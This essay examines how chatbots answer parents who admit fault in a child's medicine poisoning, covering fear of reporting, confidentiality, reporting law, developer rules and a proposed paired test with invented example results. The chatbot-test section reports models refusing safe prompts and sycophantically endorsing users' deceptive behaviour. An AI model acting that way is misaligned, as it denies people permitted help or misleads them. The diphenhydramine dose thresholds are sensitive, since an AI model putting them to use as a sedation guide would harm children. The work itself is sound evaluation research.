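The boy's mother could write that he found the bottle, that she left it open, that she misread the syringe and gave him double the dose, or that she gave him the drug to make him sleep. His weight, the toxic dose and the way his body handles the drug are the same in each case. But what she knows about the dose he took differs, and so do the questions an adviser should ask.

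If the boy got into the bottle himself, nobody measured what he drank. His mother may see only that 40 mL is missing and that the floor is sticky. If he swallowed all of it, the dose was 100 mg, or 8.3 mg/kg, so a cautious adviser would send him to hospital whether or not she had admitted leaving the bottle open.

If the mother misread the syringe, she knows how much she gave and when, and by the same standard the boy can stay at home. So there can be a good medical reason to give less urgent advice to a parent who admits an error than to one who doesn't. The adviser should still ask about earlier doses, which she may also have misread, and about cold remedies that contain the same drug.

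If she gave it to make him sleep, which US labels warn against, she probably knows the volume as well. The adviser also needs to know whether she has done this on other nights and whether she gave him anything else. Drowsiness is harder to interpret, because a mother who wanted her son to sleep may take a symptom of overdose as a sign that the medicine is working. Her message also raises a concern about what she will do tomorrow night, which calculating tonight's dose doesn't address.

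### Does fear of blame keep parents from calling?

In Family Time Magazine's *You're NOT a Bad Parent* (2013), a doctor from the Illinois Poison Center writes that parents have told him they would have called the center but didn't want to look bad, or were afraid he would report them to the state's child-protection agency. An article from the Archdiocese of St. Louis about the Missouri Poison Center also says that parents often blame themselves and may worry about how others will see them. The doctor has no reason to invent such remarks, but we can't tell from them how common the fear is.

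Two small studies of mothers and poison centers found other obstacles. *Exploring barriers to utilization of poison centers* (2000) reports on seven focus groups with 43 low-income mothers in the United States. English-speaking mothers didn't know what the centers offered, preferred 911 and questioned the staff's credentials, while Spanish-speaking mothers worried about the language. *Assessing poisoning risks related to storage of household hazardous materials* describes a later focus group, where the obstacles were trouble finding the number, doubts about round-the-clock service and, again, language. Neither list includes fear of being reported, though a mother may find it harder to tell a group of strangers that she was afraid of losing her child than that she didn't have the number.

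In a survey of 371 caregivers who had brought a child to an emergency department after a possible poisoning, those with government insurance were more likely than others to think that poison centers report such calls to the authorities. This difference doesn't show how many of them avoided calling because of that belief.

The evidence is better for people who use drugs. A 2026 review, *Understanding Barriers to Disclosure of and Treatment for Substance Use During Pregnancy*, found 14 studies in which fear of child-protection services kept pregnant women from disclosing drug use. One woman who smoked marijuana skipped all prenatal care because of this fear. In *Post-overdose interventions triggered by calling 911*, nearly all the respondents were hesitant to call an ambulance for someone else's overdose, and one mother said her main worry was her children. Another respondent said she always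 called, partly because she had already lost her children.

These people had more to fear from the authorities than a parent whose toddler has licked some dish soap. The findings apply more directly when a toddler has swallowed a parent's methadone, and a delay in that case could also be fatal.

Fear can keep people from calling, and it can also lead callers to withhold facts. A dispatcher interviewed for *Exploring the challenges to telephone triage in pre-hospital emergency care* took a call about a daughter who had swallowed ten tranquilizers. When the dispatcher asked whether she had taken anything else, the caller said no. Hospital staff later found that she had also drunk alcohol, which makes a tranquilizer overdose more dangerous. Her parents had concealed it because of the stigma.

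The caregiver isn't always a parent. *Voices from the Ground* (Puvanachandra, Mugeere and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten focus groups in Uganda. Participants blamed parents and maids for leaving toxic substances within a child's reach, and described mothers who gave too much medicine because they couldn't read the instructions. A maid could lose her job by admitting such a mistake.

Parents who don't call a poison center may take their child to the hospital unnecessarily. According to Rutgers' *Calling the Poison Center Could Prevent Many ER Visits For Young Kids*, toxicologists reviewed 348 accidental exposures in children under six whose families had gone to an emergency department in New Jersey without calling first. About 65 percent of the children could have stayed at home. The families' reasons for not calling aren't known, so shame may have played little part.

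A parent who is too ashamed to call a poison center might prefer a chatbot, because no other person hears the admission. If so, chatbots may receive more admissions of fault than poison centers do, so their replies to these messages are worth testing.

### How confidential is a call?

American poison centers try to reassure callers who fear being reported. Missouri Poison Center's *Common Poison Center Myths* promises that calls are "100% confidential" and that nobody will report callers to the authorities. In CBS News' *This Is Poison Control Awareness Week*, staff from the Philadelphia center say they neither judge nor report anyone. Maryland Poison Center's *The Truth Behind Poison Myths* is more careful. It says the center protects health information under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as a doctor's office would, but shares data with the health department when a caller suspects food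 poisoning from a restaurant.

These promises hold for nearly all calls, but the law makes an exception for suspected abuse. All 50 states require healthcare workers to report it, and 18 require everyone to, according to *Injury Patterns and Demographics in Child and Adolescent Assault Victims*. HIPAA allows such reports. So a poison center nurse who suspects that a caller is drugging a child on purpose can't rely on a promise of complete confidentiality.

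Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Pediatric Poisoning* (2022, updated December 2024) gives criteria for reporting. It covers children from six months to six years and is meant for clinicians with a legal duty to report. It cites the American Academy of Pediatrics' view that "even the most careful caregiver may experience a brief lapse of supervision". The main grounds for a report are suspicions that a caregiver gave a drug to injure, intoxicate or sicken the child, knowingly gave an illicit drug, exposed the child through their own illicit drug use or dealing, or neglected the child while intoxicated.

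By these criteria, a child finding a bottle would not ordinarily lead to a report, even if the mother had left it open. The same lapse might lead to one if it had happened before or put the child in intensive care. The criteria don't include misreading a syringe, but they probably cover giving a child medicine to make him sleep, if "intoxicate" includes sedation. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* (Dervišević, Ajanović and colleagues, 2026) defines drug-facilitated child abuse as covertly giving a child a drug without a medical reason, most often to sedate, control or harm the child, and includes antihistamines such as diphenhydramine among the drugs involved. It also states that an accidental poisoning is not in itself evidence of neglect.

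One of the hospital's additional criteria for a report is a caregiver's failure to seek prudent care after the exposure, so a parent who stays silent for fear of being reported could make a report more likely. The hospital doesn't treat cannabis as an illicit drug for this purpose unless it is clearly part of an illegal drug business, so a parent whose child has eaten a cannabis gummy may be less likely to be reported than they think.

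Reporting rules differ between countries. In Norway, all health personnel must report suspected severe maltreatment, as *Reasons for reported suspicion of child maltreatment* explains. German law permits doctors to inform the youth welfare office about a child at risk, and since 2021 doctors should do so when the danger is urgent. These rules cover health workers in general, and a poison center may apply them in its own way.

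A chatbot that repeats "you won't be reported" is therefore making a promise the poison center may be unable to keep. It would be more accurate to say that poison centers don't report ordinary accidents. The chatbot also shouldn't suggest that its conversation has the same protection as a call, since HIPAA generally doesn't cover consumer chatbots.

### What chatbot tests have measured

None of the poisoning tests described so far appears to have compared replies to the same case with and without an admission of fault. The comparison of 800 poison center cases excluded self-harm, the most common kind of deliberate exposure. The closest evidence comes from tests of two opposite mistakes, refusing to help and excusing the user too readily.

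A needless refusal occurs when a chatbot declines a safe request because it sounds harmful. A message such as "I drugged my son so he'd sleep, what do I do?" could easily cause one. The best-known test for such refusals, *XSTest* (Paul Röttger and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe prompts, including one that asks how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. With its standard instructions, Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of the safe prompts outright. In *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024), a much larger test, models that rejected more harmful requests also tended to reject more safe ones.

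Llama 2 is long out of date, and newer models may refuse much less often. These tests also cover a different problem, because the Python question only sounds harmful, while the mother who drugged her son may really have hurt him. But he has already swallowed the medicine, so refusing to help her doesn't protect him.

The opposite mistake may be more likely with current chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, compared how 11 models and people responded to users' accounts of their own behavior. The models endorsed the users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The accounts were mostly about personal relationships, not medical emergencies. Still, a chatbot that behaved this way might tell the mother that every exhausted parent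 has been there, and leave her thinking she could do it again.

### What the developers' rules say

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for how their models should behave when someone is in danger. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, says that Claude should by default always "refer users to relevant emergency services or provide basic safety information" when a life is at risk. This applies even when a company has limited Claude to other subjects in its product, so a shopping assistant should still tell the parent of an unconscious child to call an ambulance.

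The constitution also warns against lecturing users who haven't asked for ethical guidance and against needlessly assuming bad intent. But it says Claude shouldn't help someone who has clearly shown an intention to harm others. It rules out white lies too, so Claude could tell the mother who misread the syringe that dosing mistakes are common, which is true, but not that she did nothing wrong.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). One aim of the *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent OpenAI's models "from causing serious harm to users or others". The February 2025 version includes a rule headed "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", according to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

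These documents describe how the models are meant to behave, but OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude's behavior may fall short of the constitution. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published with the February update, reports early results on how well the company's models followed the Spec. But a model could follow most of the rules most of the time and still handle a parent's admission badly, and finding out would require testing it on such messages.

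### How should a chatbot respond to an admission?

One view is that the chatbot should give urgent help first and pass no judgment. The child needs the same care whoever was at fault, and a parent who feels accused can close the chat before giving the child's weight. Poison center staff seem to work this way. The main objection is that if the reply deals only with tonight's dose, the mother who gave the medicine for sleep may reasonably conclude that the amount was fine and use it again.

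Others would add a child-protection message when the act was deliberate. A clinician hearing the same admission might have to report it, and the child may face dangers besides the drug. *Caffeine-Related Deaths* cites an estimate that about 20 percent of poisoned children may show evidence of physical abuse. The figure is secondhand and appears in a discussion of deliberate poisoning, so it is not evidence about ordinary accidents.

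The objection to mentioning child protection is that it could frighten the mother away from the hospital, as it frightened some pregnant women away from prenatal care. A chatbot can also misread an ambiguous message, since "I gave him the medicine" could describe a normal dose, a mistake or abuse. Much depends on how the chatbot words its answer. *Development of an Electronic Screening and Brief Intervention* describes a digital program for families that acknowledges the fear of child-protection services and explains when home visitors do and don't have to report drug use. A chatbot could similarly advise the mother not to give the medicine again, to tell the doctor exactly what she gave and when, and to ask for help with her son's sleep.

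A third view is that the chatbot should be cautious if the user may still intend harm. Some information that is useful after an accident could also help someone plan the next poisoning. In the diphenhydramine example, a good reply to the mother whose son found the bottle might explain that he can stay at home if he swallowed less than 7.5 mg/kg. A mother who is sedating her son could use the same sentence as a dosing guide. The case for caution is stronger if she asks how much more she can give, or whether a blood test would detect the drug.

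But many innocent parents would come under suspicion, because a frightened person may phrase things badly. Suspicion is also no reason to withhold a referral, since advice to call an ambulance doesn't help anyone poison a child. A chatbot that suspects harm could leave out the toxic dose and still give the number of the poison center, where a specialist can ask questions and decide what to disclose.

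All three views allow the chatbot to begin with the right referral, and they differ mainly about what should follow it. The first view is the most convincing for accidents and mistakes, which make up nearly all exposures in small children. If the act was deliberate, the reply should also tell the parent plainly that they must not do it again. Without evidence of how parents react, it is harder to decide whether the reply should mention child protection by name.

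### A paired test

Researchers could measure the effect of an admission by sending a chatbot each scenario twice, with and without the admission, and keeping everything else the same. "He found the bottle" and "I gave him 10 mL" would be a poor pair because the second message also supplies the dose. A better pair would be "He has had 10 mL" and "He has had 10 mL, I gave it to him to make him sleep."

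Suppose researchers test 100 such pairs and score only whether the reply gives the correct referral. The following results are invented.

| | Correct with admission | Wrong with admission |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without admission | 80 | 8 |
| Wrong without admission | 2 | 10 |

The chatbot gives the correct referral in 88 scenarios without the admission and in 82 with it, a drop of 6 points. The exact McNemar test, a standard test for paired results like these, ignores the 90 scenarios in which the admission made no difference. It asks how surprising an 8-to-2 split would be among the other ten if the admission were equally likely to help or hurt. The chance of two or fewer gains in ten is

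(1 + 10 + 45) ÷ 2¹⁰ = 56 ÷ 1,024 = 0.055.

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided split in the other direction gives p = 0.11, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the researchers couldn't rule out chance. An approximate 95 percent interval for the drop runs from about zero to 12 points, so the true effect could be negligible or serious.

A hundred pairs are therefore too few. If the admission caused 8 percent of scenarios to lose the correct referral and 2 percent to gain it, a test of this size would miss the effect more often than not. The researchers would need roughly 220 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and somewhat more with the exact test.

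The test also needs a control, since any added sentence might change a reply. Researchers could add a neutral remark of similar length, such as "I was in the kitchen at the time," to a third copy of each scenario. If that remark reduces referrals as much as the admission does, the admission of fault isn't the cause of the drop.

Evaluations should report results for left-open bottles, dosing mistakes and deliberate sedation separately, with enough pairs for each. If all eight lost referrals came from the deliberate cases, a combined drop of 6 points would make the chatbot look slightly worse with every parent who admits fault, even though it failed only the children whose parents had sedated them on purpose.
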